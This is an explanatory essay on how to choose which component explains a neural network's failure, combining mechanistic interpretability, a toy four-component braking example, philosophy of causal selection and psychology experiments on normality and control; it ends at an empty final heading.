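# Criteria for which components explain a neural network's failure

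## What does it mean for a component to explain a failure?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. A training process adjusts the network's numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes the rules by hand, and even the developers usually do not know what each number does. When the network gets something wrong, they would like to know which part was responsible. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations, has produced tools for finding such parts.

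Nearly the whole network helps produce a wrong output, but an explanation that lists nearly the whole network is useless. Whoever explains the failure has to pick out a few parts. Philosophers call this causal selection. In *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, Franklin-Hall (2015) asks which of the factors necessary for an event we highlight and label as causes, and which we omit or demote to background conditions. Philosophers dispute whether any principle governs the choice. Programmers face the same problem when they debug ordinary software. The chapter *Causes and Effects* in the debugging textbook *Why Programs Fail* sets them the task of isolating "not only a cause but the actual cause of a failure".

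### The parts of a network

A component is any part of a network that someone can single out and intervene on. The smallest is a weight, a single number by which the network multiplies a signal. A neuron adds up many weighted signals, usually adds a constant called a bias, applies a simple function and passes on the result, which is its activation. A layer is a group of neurons or similar units that work in parallel, and its output feeds the next layer. Transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, also have attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. For example, a head might link a pronoun to the name it stands for. After training, weights stay the same for every input, while activations change with the input.

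Features and circuits aren't specified in the network's code, so researchers have to find them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure, often a direction, in the space of a component's possible activations. A feature corresponds to a concept, and strengthening or weakening it affects the behaviour connected with that concept. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence.

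Researchers began looking for features because the more obvious units proved to be poor ones. Single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that each responds strongly to two or more unrelated concepts and influences behaviour connected with each. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) reports the same of attention heads and cites evidence that whole layers are too coarse a unit. It asks how best to carve a network "at its joints". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) questions whether there is only one correct way to divide a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without supposing that only one of these levels is real. The best level for studying a network likewise depends largely on whether the researcher wants to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception.

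If that is right, and the comparison with biology makes it plausible, researchers do much of the choosing of which components could explain a failure before they ask what caused it. For example, an engineer who works only with layers can attribute a failure only to a layer.

### Interventions

Intervening on a component means setting it to a chosen value and letting the rest of the network run as usual. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes this as do(h := h̃), where h is the activity at some place in the network and h̃ is its replacement. The experimenter then compares the new output with the old one. The replacement may be zero or an average (ablation), or it may come from a run on a different input (activation patching). Networks are unusually well suited to this kind of experiment because anyone with access can rerun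 the same input with a single number changed.

A component is causally relevant to an outcome when some change to it alone would change that outcome. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* argues that these models are mathematical in nature and that it is better not to think of them in strict causal terms, though interventions on them still make sense. The definition of relevance still applies on that view, since it depends only on what the output would be if a given component were different.

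### Failure needs a standard

A car that does not brake has failed if there is a pedestrian in the road, but the same output is correct if the road is empty. So the output alone does not determine whether anything went wrong. It has to be judged against a standard, which may be a correct label, a written specification, or what the developer intended. These standards can conflict. For example, a network trained on mislabelled photographs may reproduce the labels perfectly and still not do what the developer intended.

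*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) defines a failure as a case in which the system does not comply with its specification. A later paper, *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026), makes this definition precise for a simulated car with a neural controller that has to steer around obstacles. A function returns 1 if the drive meets the task and otherwise a negative number, with a different number for each obstacle the car might hit. The paper then explains why the car failed in that specific way. If someone removes an obstacle and the car hits a different one, the original failure counts as avoided, even though the car still crashes. How finely the specification distinguishes between failures therefore affects what counts as an explanation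 of one.

### A braking example

A hypothetical braking system, far simpler than any real one, has four components, A, B, C and D. Each contributes a number, and the car brakes if A + B + C + D is above 0.

A is a detector that responds to obstacles. B is a bias that the team running the car can reset. C is an attention head that suppresses braking, and the team does not know about it. D comes from an encoder, which converts the camera image into numbers for the rest of the system. Another company supplied the encoder, and it is frozen, so the team cannot retrain it. In both inputs below, a pedestrian stands ahead and the car should brake.

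| Component | Normal input | Failing input | A change that would have prevented the failure | Sum after that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, detector | 1.0 | 0.5 | raise to 1.0 | 0.3 |
| B, resettable bias | −0.8 | −0.8 | raise to −0.5 | 0.1 |
| C, unknown suppressing head | −0.5 | −0.5 | raise to 0 | 0.3 |
| D, frozen third-party encoder | 0.6 | 0.6 | raise to 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 0.3 (brakes) | −0.2 (does not brake) | | |

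All four components are causally relevant to the failure, and the size of the change needed to prevent it does not distinguish them either. Because the system only adds, raising any one of the four by more than 0.2 would have been enough.

Naming A is a good answer to one question about the failure, since A is what dropped. It is less obviously the answer for a team that has to get the car back on the road tonight and cannot improve the detector before then.

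### Why causal relevance is not enough

Singling out one cause of a failure is especially hard in real networks, because the output depends on a vast number of weights and activations, and a large enough change to almost any of them can alter it. The essay *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* does not require a debuggable explanation to identify a single privileged cause of an output, since a model's behaviour runs through "deep, branching causal pathways with redundancy".

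*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) sets a stricter criterion than causal relevance. It examines whether language models' explanations of their own answers draw on what really drove the answer, in this case a cue planted in the prompt that names a wrong option. If interfering with a site in the network changes the explanation, that site is causally relevant, but so is any site the model needs to produce fluent text. To show that a site is relevant to the particular difference under investigation, the paper requires that replacing the cue's representation with that of a different cue push the explanation towards the different cue, and do so by more than a matched intervention that carries no information about the cue's identity.

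Testing components one at a time can also miss causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses overdetermination, where several similar causes of the same effect operate at once, so removing one of them makes no difference. Yaacov and colleagues describe a car crash in which obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough by themselves to reproduce the collision, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 from the full scene doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two obstacles alone would not have caused it. The obstacles are parts of the road scene, and the experimenters treat the controller itself as a black box, but the same logic applies to two attention heads when either can compensate for the loss of the other.

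Yaacov and colleagues use the case to separate two goals. An engineer who wants to reproduce the failure, perhaps to generate more test cases, should keep a set such as 3, 5 and 6. An engineer who wants to avoid it should remove a set such as 1 and 3. Neither set can be worked out from the other. The causal facts are the same for both engineers, but the right explanation changes with their purpose. Causal selection is interest-relative in this sense, meaning that it depends on the asker's goal, knowledge or situation as well as on the causal facts.

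### Contrast

Much of this dependence comes from the question itself. "Why did the car not brake?" is incomplete until we specify a contrast, which can be either what might have happened instead or another occasion when the car did brake. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003), Jonathan Schaffer describes a view on which every causal claim has four places and takes the form "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*". The philosopher J. L. Mackie reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He held that when we ask what caused an explosion, we are asking what distinguishes this case from others, within some range, in which no explosion occurred. He called that range the causal field. Anything in the description of the field is ruled out as a cause because it is the same in every case.

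In the braking system, if the field is "this car, running this software, with a pedestrian ahead", then B, C and D have the same values in the successful case and the failing one, and only A differs. We can instead compare the car as it was with the same car after its bias is reset to −0.5, at the same moment on the same road and with A at 0.5 both times. The reset car brakes. These two cases differ only in B, and A is now part of the background. Comparing the original car with a sister car whose encoder contributes 0.9 would identify D in the same way.

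A contrast rules out many candidate explanations, but someone still has to choose the contrast. The four numbers don't determine whether the right comparison is yesterday's successful drive or tomorrow's repaired car.

### One error or a class of errors

A related choice is how much the explanation has to cover. Sharkey and colleagues trace two strands of interpretability research to the questions of why a model made one particular decision and how it solves a general class of problems. We can likewise ask why a model failed on one input or why it fails on a class of inputs, and the answers can differ.

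Suppose the team collects many failures to brake and finds two patterns. In one, A falls to 0.5, as before. In the other, A stays at 1.0 but the suppressing head, C, strengthens to −0.9, which gives 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.6 = −0.1. Compared with the normal input, A explains each failure of the first kind and C each failure of the second, but neither explains why the car keeps failing to brake. Changing the bias, B, to −0.5 would have prevented both kinds, with sums of 0.1 and 0.2, even though B was the same in every case. The most useful explanation for the whole class may be that B leaves the system too little margin, although in any single case it looks like a fixed background condition.

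The evidence differs too. Joshi and colleagues separate the effect of an intervention over a set of prompts, which ablation and patching experiments usually measure, from the claim that a certain change would have altered the output on one particular prompt. Restoring C to −0.5 across the team's whole collection would raise the average rate of braking, because it repairs every failure of the second kind. It would do nothing for a failure of the first kind, where C was already at −0.5. Joshi and colleagues regard claims about a single case as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strict for a toy system, where anyone can rerun the failing input with one number changed and see the output. They also warn that a change that would have fixed one prompt may fix no others, which is harder to dispute.

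### Four criteria

People often use four considerations to choose one cause among many, and each leads to a different choice for the original braking failure.

Under the controllability criterion, the component that explains the failure is the one someone could change to prevent it. For the team, that component is B, the one part it can reset. In *Causal Control*, Ross defends a version of this idea for medicine, arguing that the causes researchers select for a disease trait are those that give a certain type of control over it.

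The opposite criterion, lack of control, selects the component that the designers or operators did not set or cannot reliably set. Here, that component is D, which came from outside already frozen.

The ignorance criterion selects the component whose state or role the asker did not know. Here that is C, the suppressing head, because a team that understood its detector, bias and encoder but not this head would still have been surprised by the failure.

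The variability criterion selects the component whose state differs between failing and successful cases. Here that is A, which fell from 1.0 to 0.5 while the other three did not change.

Only the last of these answers can be read from the table of numbers, and it also requires deciding which successful cases to compare. The others depend on facts about people. For the company that supplied the encoder, D is the controllable part. Once the team learns about the suppressing head, C stops being the answer under ignorance, though the network has not changed. The example also separates the criteria more cleanly than a real network would, because its labels are stipulated. Nobody set C by hand either, so in practice one component could easily satisfy both ignorance and lack of control.

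No published work appears to set out all four criteria together, although several cover some of the same ground. Cheng and Novick (1991), writing on how people distinguish causes from mere conditions, discuss accounts based on what would inform the inquirer and accounts based on what covaries with the effect over a chosen set of events. These correspond roughly to ignorance and variability. David Lewis, whom Schaffer quotes, mentions abnormal causes and those under human control among the ones we may single out. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of what the social sciences can offer AI researchers, covers abnormality, controllability and the contrast between facts and "foils", the things that might have happened instead. *iLLuMinaTE* (2024), a system that uses a language model to explain predictions about students' performance, has one prompt for eliciting causes the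 student does not already know about and another for causes that are abnormal, recent and within the student's control. None of these works treats lack of control as a separate criterion. The four criteria are best taken as a way of organizing literatures that developed separately, not as an agreed list.

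## Is the choice among causes arbitrary?

Four engineers could agree about every number in the braking system and still each name a different component as the cause, which makes the choice look like a matter of taste. John Stuart Mill took a similar view of causes in general in *A System of Logic* (1843), where he wrote of the "capricious manner" in which we select one condition of an event and call it the cause. He held that the cause, strictly speaking, is the whole set of conditions, and that there is no scientific ground for singling out one of them.

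David Lewis's 1973 paper "Causation" analyses causes in terms of what would have happened without them, which makes the oxygen in the air as much a cause of a forest fire as the lightning. Lewis granted that we often single out one cause, but he did not try to explain how we choose it: "I have nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination."

The choice among causes depends on people's interests, but that doesn't make every choice equally good. What people want to know or do determines what they are asking when they ask for the cause. The facts then settle the answer, whatever anyone would like it to be. Similarly, the best route to the station depends on whether you are walking or driving, but once you have decided that, some routes are better than others. Woodward defends the same view of causes in *What Explains Causal Selection?* (2025). He isn't troubled that different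 causal questions reflect different interests, because once someone has specified the question, whether an answer is correct is often an objective matter.

### Rare causes and common ones

Psychologists have found a fairly strong pattern in which causes people select, which we wouldn't expect if the choice were arbitrary. Bebb and Beebee's *Causal selection and egalitarianism* (2024) describes a well-known experiment by Knobe and Fraser, in which 18 students read a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens, but professors are not. One of each takes a pen, and the receptionist later has none left when she needs to write down an important message. The students tended to agree that the professor caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant did. Such a small sample is weak evidence, but many later studies found the same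 effect in larger and more varied groups.

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) varied the causal structure in *Normality and actual causal strength* and found evidence against an obvious explanation, that people want to blame the professor. They count an event as abnormal if it is rare or breaks a rule. Their first experiment, with 426 participants after exclusions, used four short stories about two people, Suzy and Billy. In one story, both walk into a room with a motion detector. The detector goes off only when two people are in the room in one version, while one person is enough in another. Suzy is supposed to be there. Some participants read that Billy was too, and others that he was supposed to stay away. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. Each participant read one version of one story.

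A second experiment, with 370 participants, replaced rules with frequencies. In one example, a professor gets a new computer if two committees both approve the request or, in another version, if either does. The budget committee approves either almost every request or almost none.

| Average agreement that the event caused the outcome | Event abnormal | Event normal |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, outcome requires both events | 5.61 | 3.37 |
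| Rules, either event is enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Frequencies, outcome requires both events | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Frequencies, either event is enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

People favour the abnormal event as the cause when the outcome requires both events, and the normal one when either is enough. This reversal is hard to explain by blame, since a rule-breaker should look worse in both cases. Motives may still play some part. The preference for the rule-breaker was weaker in the one story with a good outcome, perhaps because participants didn't want to give him credit for it.

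### The necessity-sufficiency measure

Icard and colleagues explain the reversal with a formula. Suppose that C and A are two possible causes of an effect E, and that all three occurred. Someone who wonders whether C caused E imagines other ways things could have gone. Sometimes they imagine C absent, and ask whether E would have failed to happen with everything else as it was. The probability that it would have failed is C's necessity strength. At other times they imagine C present, and ask whether E would still happen if other conditions varied. That probability is C's sufficiency strength. The causal strength of C is the average of the two, weighted by how often each kind of imagining occurs:

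causal strength of C = P(C absent) × necessity strength + P(C present) × sufficiency strength

If E requires both causes, the necessity strength of C is 1, because E would not have happened without it. Its sufficiency strength is P(A), because C produces E only when A is there too. The formula becomes 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A). If either cause is enough, the necessity strength is 0, because A would have produced E anyway, and the sufficiency strength is 1. The formula then reduces to P(C). For one cause with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.9, this gives:

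| Cause | E requires both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rare (0.1) | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 |
| Common (0.9) | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 |

For rules, P(C) stands for how readily people imagine C, and Icard and colleagues assume that people imagine permitted actions more readily than forbidden ones. The formula also fits an older finding that when winning a game requires both a coin flip and a dice roll, people give the coin flip less credit if the dice roll was unlikely to succeed. In the formula, a lower P(A) reduces the strength of C when E requires both C and A, and makes no difference when either is enough.

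### Harder tests

In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) tested the formula over a much wider range of probabilities. In their scenario, Joe draws a green ball from one box and a blue ball from another, and wins a dollar. They set the chance of drawing each colour at ten levels from 0.1 to 1, which gives 100 combinations. Joe needed both balls to win in the first experiment, which had 999 participants, but only one of them in the second, which had 1,013. Both effects from Icard and colleagues' experiments appeared again, and across the 100 combinations the formula's predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.73 in the first experiment and 0.64 in the second.

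The fit was far from perfect. When Joe needed both balls and the green one was certain, the green ball's average rating fell to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the trend at lower probabilities predicted at least 0.41. Individual ratings were scattered across the whole scale, so the pattern describes groups much better than it describes any one person.

Quillien and Lucas, in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection* (2023), propose a rival account. People imagine many alternatives to what happened, mostly ones that are likely and close to the actual events, and judge C a strong cause of E if the two are highly correlated across those alternatives, according to this account. Both accounts predict the reversal in ordinary two-cause stories, so Quillien and Lucas designed games for which the accounts' predictions differ.

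In one game, a player draws a ball from each of four urns and needs three coloured balls to win. In two of the urns one ball in ten is coloured, and in the other two nine in ten are. The player draws four coloured balls, so no single draw is necessary for the win. The necessity-sufficiency measure therefore gives higher scores to the likely draws, but the 37 participants rated the unlikely draws higher, at 6.45 versus 5.35 on a nine-point scale.

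In another game, three urns had chances of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 of yielding a coloured ball, and two coloured balls were enough to win. When all three draws succeeded, the 191 people in the main analysis gave the 0.5 draw the highest rating, 6.52, against 5.52 for the unlikely draw and 5.12 for the likely one. A separate group of 197 saw a game with the same rules and odds, but the 0.95 urn yielded a black ball. They rated the 0.05 draw above the 0.5 draw, 7.65 to 6.36. Changing the result of one draw therefore changed which draw people thought most important.

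The correlation account does not always match people's ratings best. In a game with 545 participants, the player needed an orange ball, with a chance of 0.95, and at least one purple ball from two urns with chances of 0.9 and 0.05. The necessity-sufficiency measure had a correlation of 0.98 with average ratings, compared with 0.80 for the correlation account.

Woodward thinks a simpler rule explains the results of the 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 game. The rule takes the most likely combination of successful draws that was enough to win and selects the least likely draw within it. When all three draws succeeded, that combination was the 0.5 and 0.95 draws, so the rule correctly selects the 0.5 draw. It also works for the four-urn game, but it seems to fail for the orange and purple one. When all three draws succeeded there, the most likely winning pair was the orange ball and the 0.9 purple ball. The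 rule selects the purple ball, but people rated the orange ball highest.

Nobody has a formula that fits every choice among causes. This is an ordinary scientific problem, and it arises only because the choices are regular enough for a formula to predict them incorrectly.

### What selection could be for

A regular habit can still be a pointless one, or a bias. Woodward therefore asks what goals selection might serve, and considers four candidates.

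One proposal is that we select causes that combine necessity with sufficiency. We plausibly want both from a cause, but there are many ways to combine them. An older measure by the computer scientist Judea Pearl weights them differently from Icard and colleagues' formula, and it doesn't predict the preference for the more common cause when either cause is enough by itself. Woodward wants to know why the formula's weights work better, and the answer probably has to come from some further purpose.

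One reason to select a particular cause is that it is the best target for intervention. Suppose that a fire requires both a lit match and dry leaves, which occur independently with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Someone who wants a fire and can supply only one of them should supply the match, which gives a 0.9 chance of a fire, whereas supplying the leaves gives only a 0.1 chance. Someone who wants to prevent a fire can remove either. Now suppose that two diseases occur independently with the same probabilities and each is fatal alone. Eliminating the common one reduces the risk of death to 0.1, while eliminating the rare one reduces it only to 0.9. Someone who wants to cause a death could use either disease. In both cases, people tend to select the cause that is the better target for one goal and no worse for the opposite goal.

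*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) derives the same advice from an analysis of conversation. A speaker who doesn't know what decision the listener faces should cite the rare cause when the effect requires both causes, and the common one when either is enough, because that is more useful to a listener who may later want to control the effect. *Plural Causes* (2026) similarly links selection to explanations that carry over to new situations. Ross's view that medical researchers select causes that give them control is similar, although control depends on more than a cause's frequency. Lightning, for example, is rare, but hardly anyone can intervene on it.

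Woodward credits the idea of causal attribution to the psychologist Patricia Cheng. Suppose a patient has symptoms that either of two diseases could produce, and has only one of them. Without further information, a doctor should suspect the more common disease, which matches the preference for common causes when either cause is enough. When the effect requires both causes, people would have to ask what explains its absence instead. Either a missing match or missing leaves would explain the absence of a fire, and a missing match is more common, so people name the match as the cause of the fire. This is the most roundabout of the four ideas. Under it, people also reason as if they didn't know which causes were present, even though the experimenters have just told them. Woodward notes that the intervention account has a similar oddity, since under that account people judge a past event by what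 would work on other occasions.

The remaining candidate is robust sufficiency. A cause is robustly sufficient to the extent that it would produce the effect under many different background conditions. Woodward's version, unlike the others, does not depend on how often the cause itself occurs.

### Where the purposes conflict

All of these ideas except robust sufficiency, which ignores frequency, give the same answers in the standard two-cause cases. They give different answers for a malnourished patient who dies of an infection. Malnutrition alone would not have killed the patient, but many different infections could have once it had weakened the immune system. Any particular infection is rarer than malnutrition, so the necessity-sufficiency measure selects the infection. Coroners would probably also put the infection on the death certificate. But preventing that infection would have left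 the patient exposed to all the others, so it is better to intervene against malnutrition, which is also the more robust cause. Woodward expects public health researchers would tend to name malnutrition, and he thinks there is much to be said for their choice even if most people choose differently. He knows of no experiment on such cases.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller's survey of the social science of explanation, gives a similar example. A beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, even when they know which mutation the beetle has, because the temperature is necessary and neither mutation is. If a third mutation produced long wings at any temperature, they would prefer to cite that mutation rather than the temperature combined with another mutation. The survey lists necessity, sufficiency and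 robustness as separate grounds for preferring a cause, and one cause may not rank first on all three.

Another difficult case concerns something that failed to happen. Woodward discusses animations by Gerstenberg and Icard in which a ball, E, goes through a gate only if two other balls both get past blockers and hit it. When the blockers stop both balls, either blockage is enough to keep E out. The necessity-sufficiency measure favours the blockage that usually occurs, and so does optimal intervention if the aim is to get E through the gate next time, but participants split evenly between the two. Woodward suggests that they may have been thinking about how to make E miss again, for which either blockage would do. That explains the result, but only by choosing the goal to fit it. This is somewhat awkward for explaining failures, because a component that should have contributed but didn't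 is more like the blocked balls than the lit match.

### Are the other factors still causes?

Even if selection serves a purpose, the factors that nobody selects may be causes that we don't bother to mention, or they may not count as causes at all. Egalitarianism, as Bebb and Beebee define it, is the view that our ordinary concept of causation does not discriminate between selected and unselected factors. In one of their examples, Jack promises to water a neighbour's plant but forgets, and the plant dies. The plant would have lived if either Jack or the Queen had watered it. Many philosophers find it natural to call Jack's omission a cause of the death and to deny that the Queen's was.

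Bebb and Beebee see two ways for an egalitarian to explain this. The psychological process behind such judgments may be defective and produce false beliefs about causes, or people may regard the unselected factors as causes but avoid saying so because it would be irrelevant or misleading. The evidence is mixed. Clarke and colleagues told some participants that a collision had many causes, then asked whether a driver who had broken no rule was one of them. The reminder did not change the effect of rule-breaking, though 38% agreed at least slightly that she was a cause. Buckwalter gave participants a story in which a computer deletes emails only if two people log on. When they could answer that the emails were deleted because both people logged on, over 90% did. Some apparent selection may therefore arise because experiments give people no way to name every cause.

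Bebb and Beebee doubt that psychology alone can decide the matter, since some theorists who agree about the process behind selection still disagree about whether it is a bias or a proper use of the concept. Woodward avoids the dispute by holding that we have more than one concept of causation. Whether a poison caused someone's death does not depend on how often people take it, so normality does not affect every causal judgment. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock defend a role for norms but likewise confine it to a fairly specialised notion, the causation of particular events.

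The everyday use of the word "cause" matters little for a neural network. All four components of the braking system are causally relevant, whichever one someone calls the cause.

### How the question fixes the answer

Bebb and Beebee also discuss a story from philosophy in which scientists on Venus watch a forest fire on Earth through a telescope. Lightning is common on Venus and oxygen is rare. Rangers on Earth say that lightning caused the fire, and the Venusians say that oxygen did. The two groups agree about what happened in the forest but use different contrasts.

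The same can happen with the braking system. If C and D stay as they were, the car fails to brake only if the detector, A, drops to 0.5 and the bias, B, is −0.8. In a city with clear weather, A might drop on one input in ten, and nine cars in ten might have the −0.8 bias. If the two are independent, the necessity-sufficiency measure gives A's drop a strength of 0.99 and the bias a strength of 0.19. In a foggy city where A drops on nine inputs in ten and only one car in ten has the −0.8 bias, the strengths swap, even though the failing car has the same four numbers in both cities.

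This supports the claim that interests set the question, since someone has to choose the city. It also supports the claim that the facts then settle the answer, but only if the question specifies the comparison, the goal, and whether frequency should matter. The case of the malnourished patient suggests that sensible people will specify these differently. The evidence does not support the claim that any answer is acceptable. Nobody's interests could make the colour of the car's paint explain the failure, because changing it would not change the output. And an engineer who concluded that, by this measure, the bias was the stronger of the two causes in the clear-weather city would be wrong.

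## Should we name the part we can change, or the part that escaped control?

People who ask why something failed often want to stop it failing again, so a cause they can act on is more useful to them. The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood built an account of causes around this idea in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940). In his example, a car skids on a bend, overturns and catches fire. For the driver, the cause was cornering too fast. For the county surveyor, who looks after the road, it was a poor surface, and for the manufacturer it was a defect in the car's design. All three can agree about everything that happened, but each names as the cause the thing he or she could have changed.

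People also do the opposite and name the part they couldn't control. A driver who has just skidded may blame the ice and leave out the speed, which was the one thing the driver controlled. In the braking system, we would name the resettable bias, B, if we chose by controllability, and the frozen encoder, D, if we chose by lack of control. Philosophers have worked out the first criterion in far more detail than the second.

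### Whose control?

*Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation* (Popa, 2016) sets out the three senses Collingwood gave the word "cause". In one, causing someone to act means giving them a motive. In another, one natural event brings about a second. The sense that fits the car accident lies between these. In this sense, a cause is something we can produce or prevent, and by doing so produce or prevent its effect. Collingwood compared such a cause to a handle and concluded that "for a mere spectator there are no causes".

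That is hard to accept as it stands, since a passer-by who saw the skid can surely say that the car was going too fast. The philosopher William Dray offers a milder version in the chapter *Causal Laws and Causal Analysis*. Historians tend to name causes that were under human control, though not necessarily the historian's own. Dray discusses Collingwood's claim that a chemist, a night-watchman and an investigator from City Hall would each give a different cause for the same explosion, because each wants to know about different steps for avoiding the next one. A historian who describes the explosion later can adopt any of these points of view, and one writing general history may have to list several causes.

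When different people controlled different causes, we can't choose between them by asking which one was under human control. Dray gives the example of two historians who disagree about whether Hitler's invasion of Poland or Chamberlain's pledge to defend it caused the Second World War. Both acts were under human control, and Dray thinks the historians are actually arguing about who was to blame. So when someone says that a component explains a network's failure because it could have been changed, we need to know who could have changed it.

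### From some control to good control

In *Causal Control*, Ross describes how medical researchers pick out "the" cause of a disease from many relevant factors. They first set a contrast, usually between the presence and absence of the disease in living patients, across the whole population rather than in one person.

They then ask whether a factor has any control over that contrast. It does if, in some circumstances, changing it alone would change whether the disease occurs or how probable it is. Vitamin C passes this test for scurvy. Oxygen fails, although nobody could get scurvy without it, because removing oxygen kills patients instead of making them healthy. Ross points out that this makes diseases easier to explain than many everyday events. We can stop a match from lighting by throwing it into the ocean, but we don't want to get rid of a disease by killing the patient.

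Many factors still meet this criterion. Losing sleep makes people more likely to catch flu, yet doctors say a virus causes flu. To account for this, Ross ranks the remaining factors by the type of control they give.

Specific control covers all or most cases of a disease because the same factor causes each of them. Parkinson's disease seems to lack such a factor, since different combinations of factors produce different cases. In response, some researchers have kept looking for a shared process, while others have proposed splitting the disease into several.

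Control is probable if changing the factor is likely to produce the outcome we want. Ross compares a switch that turns a light on or off 99% of the time with one that works only 60% of the time. Many gene variants are relevant to schizophrenia, but each is like a very unreliable switch, which is partly why doctors don't call any of them the cause.

Control is stable when it holds across different background conditions. Vitamin C prevents scurvy in people with very different genes and surroundings. If it worked only for brown-haired people in Florida, its control over scurvy would be unstable.

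### What would make a difference and what we can do

None of these tests requires that anyone be able to make the change. Ross says that a mutation in the huntingtin gene causes Huntington's disease, even though technical and ethical limits prevent doctors from altering such genes in patients. The claim is about what would happen if the gene were different. In *Causal Explanation in Biology*, Ross gives the example of the moon, whose position affects the tides although we can't move it.

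Ross and Collingwood therefore use different criteria, although both talk about control. Under Collingwood's, a factor can become the cause when someone finds a way to change it, whereas under Ross's it was already the cause before then. Popa draws a similar contrast between Collingwood, whose idea of a cause starts from human action, and Woodward, who allows hypothetical interventions that no human could perform.

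In the braking system, the team can't retrain the encoder, D, but raising its contribution would have made the car brake. D therefore passes the test of having some control as easily as B does, so an engineer who follows Ross can't dismiss it just because it is frozen.

### Two components put to the test

Ross's three rankings can also favour a component that the team can't change. To rank the bias, B, against the suppressing head, C, which the team doesn't know about, we need to specify a change to each, such as resetting B from −0.8 to −0.5 and setting C to 0. The first two rows below are the kinds of failure the team has already collected, and the other three are further hypothetical situations. As before, the car brakes if the sum is above 0.

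| Situation | Original sum | B reset to −0.5 | C silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, detector falls to 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Pedestrian, C strengthens to −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrian, detector falls to 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian at night, C strengthens to −1.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Empty road, reflection sets the detector to 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Resetting B and silencing C give equally specific control, since either change repairs both known kinds of failure. Silencing C gives more probable control if the detector sometimes falls as far as 0.3, because resetting B is then not enough. It also gives more stable control, since it still works at night. C is therefore the better candidate by these tests, although the team has never heard of it.

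Part of C's lead comes from the size of the change. Raising B by the same 0.5, to −0.3, would give the same results as silencing C in every row except the night one. In that row, the sum would be exactly 0 and the car still wouldn't brake.

The last row counts against C because, with C silenced, the car brakes for a reflection on an empty road. This doesn't matter if the contrast covers only occasions when a pedestrian is ahead, but by that standard the best repair would be to make the car brake all the time. Ross requires that the patient survive, and a repair here must similarly leave the car able to drive.

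The third and fifth rows have identical sums. No fixed setting of B or C can separate them, because it would add the same amount to both. Only a detector or encoder that reacts differently to pedestrians and reflections could separate them.

### Blaming what nobody set

Under the lack-of-control criterion, people take what they control as given and look for the cause elsewhere. A driver blames ice, a manufacturer blames a supplier's part, and a developer blames a learned weight whose value nobody specified.

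Naming the part that escaped control can be useful. A team that sets a component deliberately has probably checked it too, so when a car fails, it makes sense to look first at the parts nobody set. The criterion also suits people who want to know what to watch for instead of what to repair. For example, a driver who expects ice can slow down, even though nobody can clear every road.

The best philosophical support comes from work on constraints, factors that limit what a system can do. Ross argues in *Causal Constraints in the Life and Social Sciences* that some constraints are causes with four further features. They limit the possible outcomes, lie outside the process they limit, change more slowly or with more difficulty than other factors, and guide an outcome without triggering it. One example, from the philosopher Fred Dretske, is a switch wired to either a bell or a light bulb. The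 wire determines which of the two turns on when someone flips the switch.

People easily overlook the wire. Ross suggests that we may be biased towards factors that act quickly and are easier to intervene on. In Ross's example, some people explain poor diets in low-income areas by individual choice and pay too little attention to the lack of nearby shops selling fresh food. An engineer who looks only for things to adjust could similarly overlook the encoder, because it stays the same from one drive to the next and the team can't change it. Yet the encoder limits what the rest of the system can respond to. If it produced the same numbers for a pedestrian in dark clothes as for an empty road, no component that relied on those numbers could tell the two apart.

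This is a good reason to pay attention to parts that are hard to change, but it doesn't justify using lack of control as a general criterion. If people tend to overlook constraints, then they don't normally name them. Constraints are also causes in Ross's usual sense, since changing them would change the outcome. And something can be hard to change even though somebody set it on purpose, like a bus route or a law.

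Attribution theory, the psychological study of the causes people give for their own and others' successes and failures, offers limited help here. In the psychologist Bernard Weiner's version, people classify causes partly by whether anyone could control them. A student might blame a failed exam on laziness, which is controllable, or on a lack of aptitude, which is not. Weiner was mainly interested in the effects of these judgments, such as anger at a lazy student and sympathy for one who lacks aptitude. People can notice whether a cause was controllable without preferring to name the uncontrollable one.

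### Control over a system that learns

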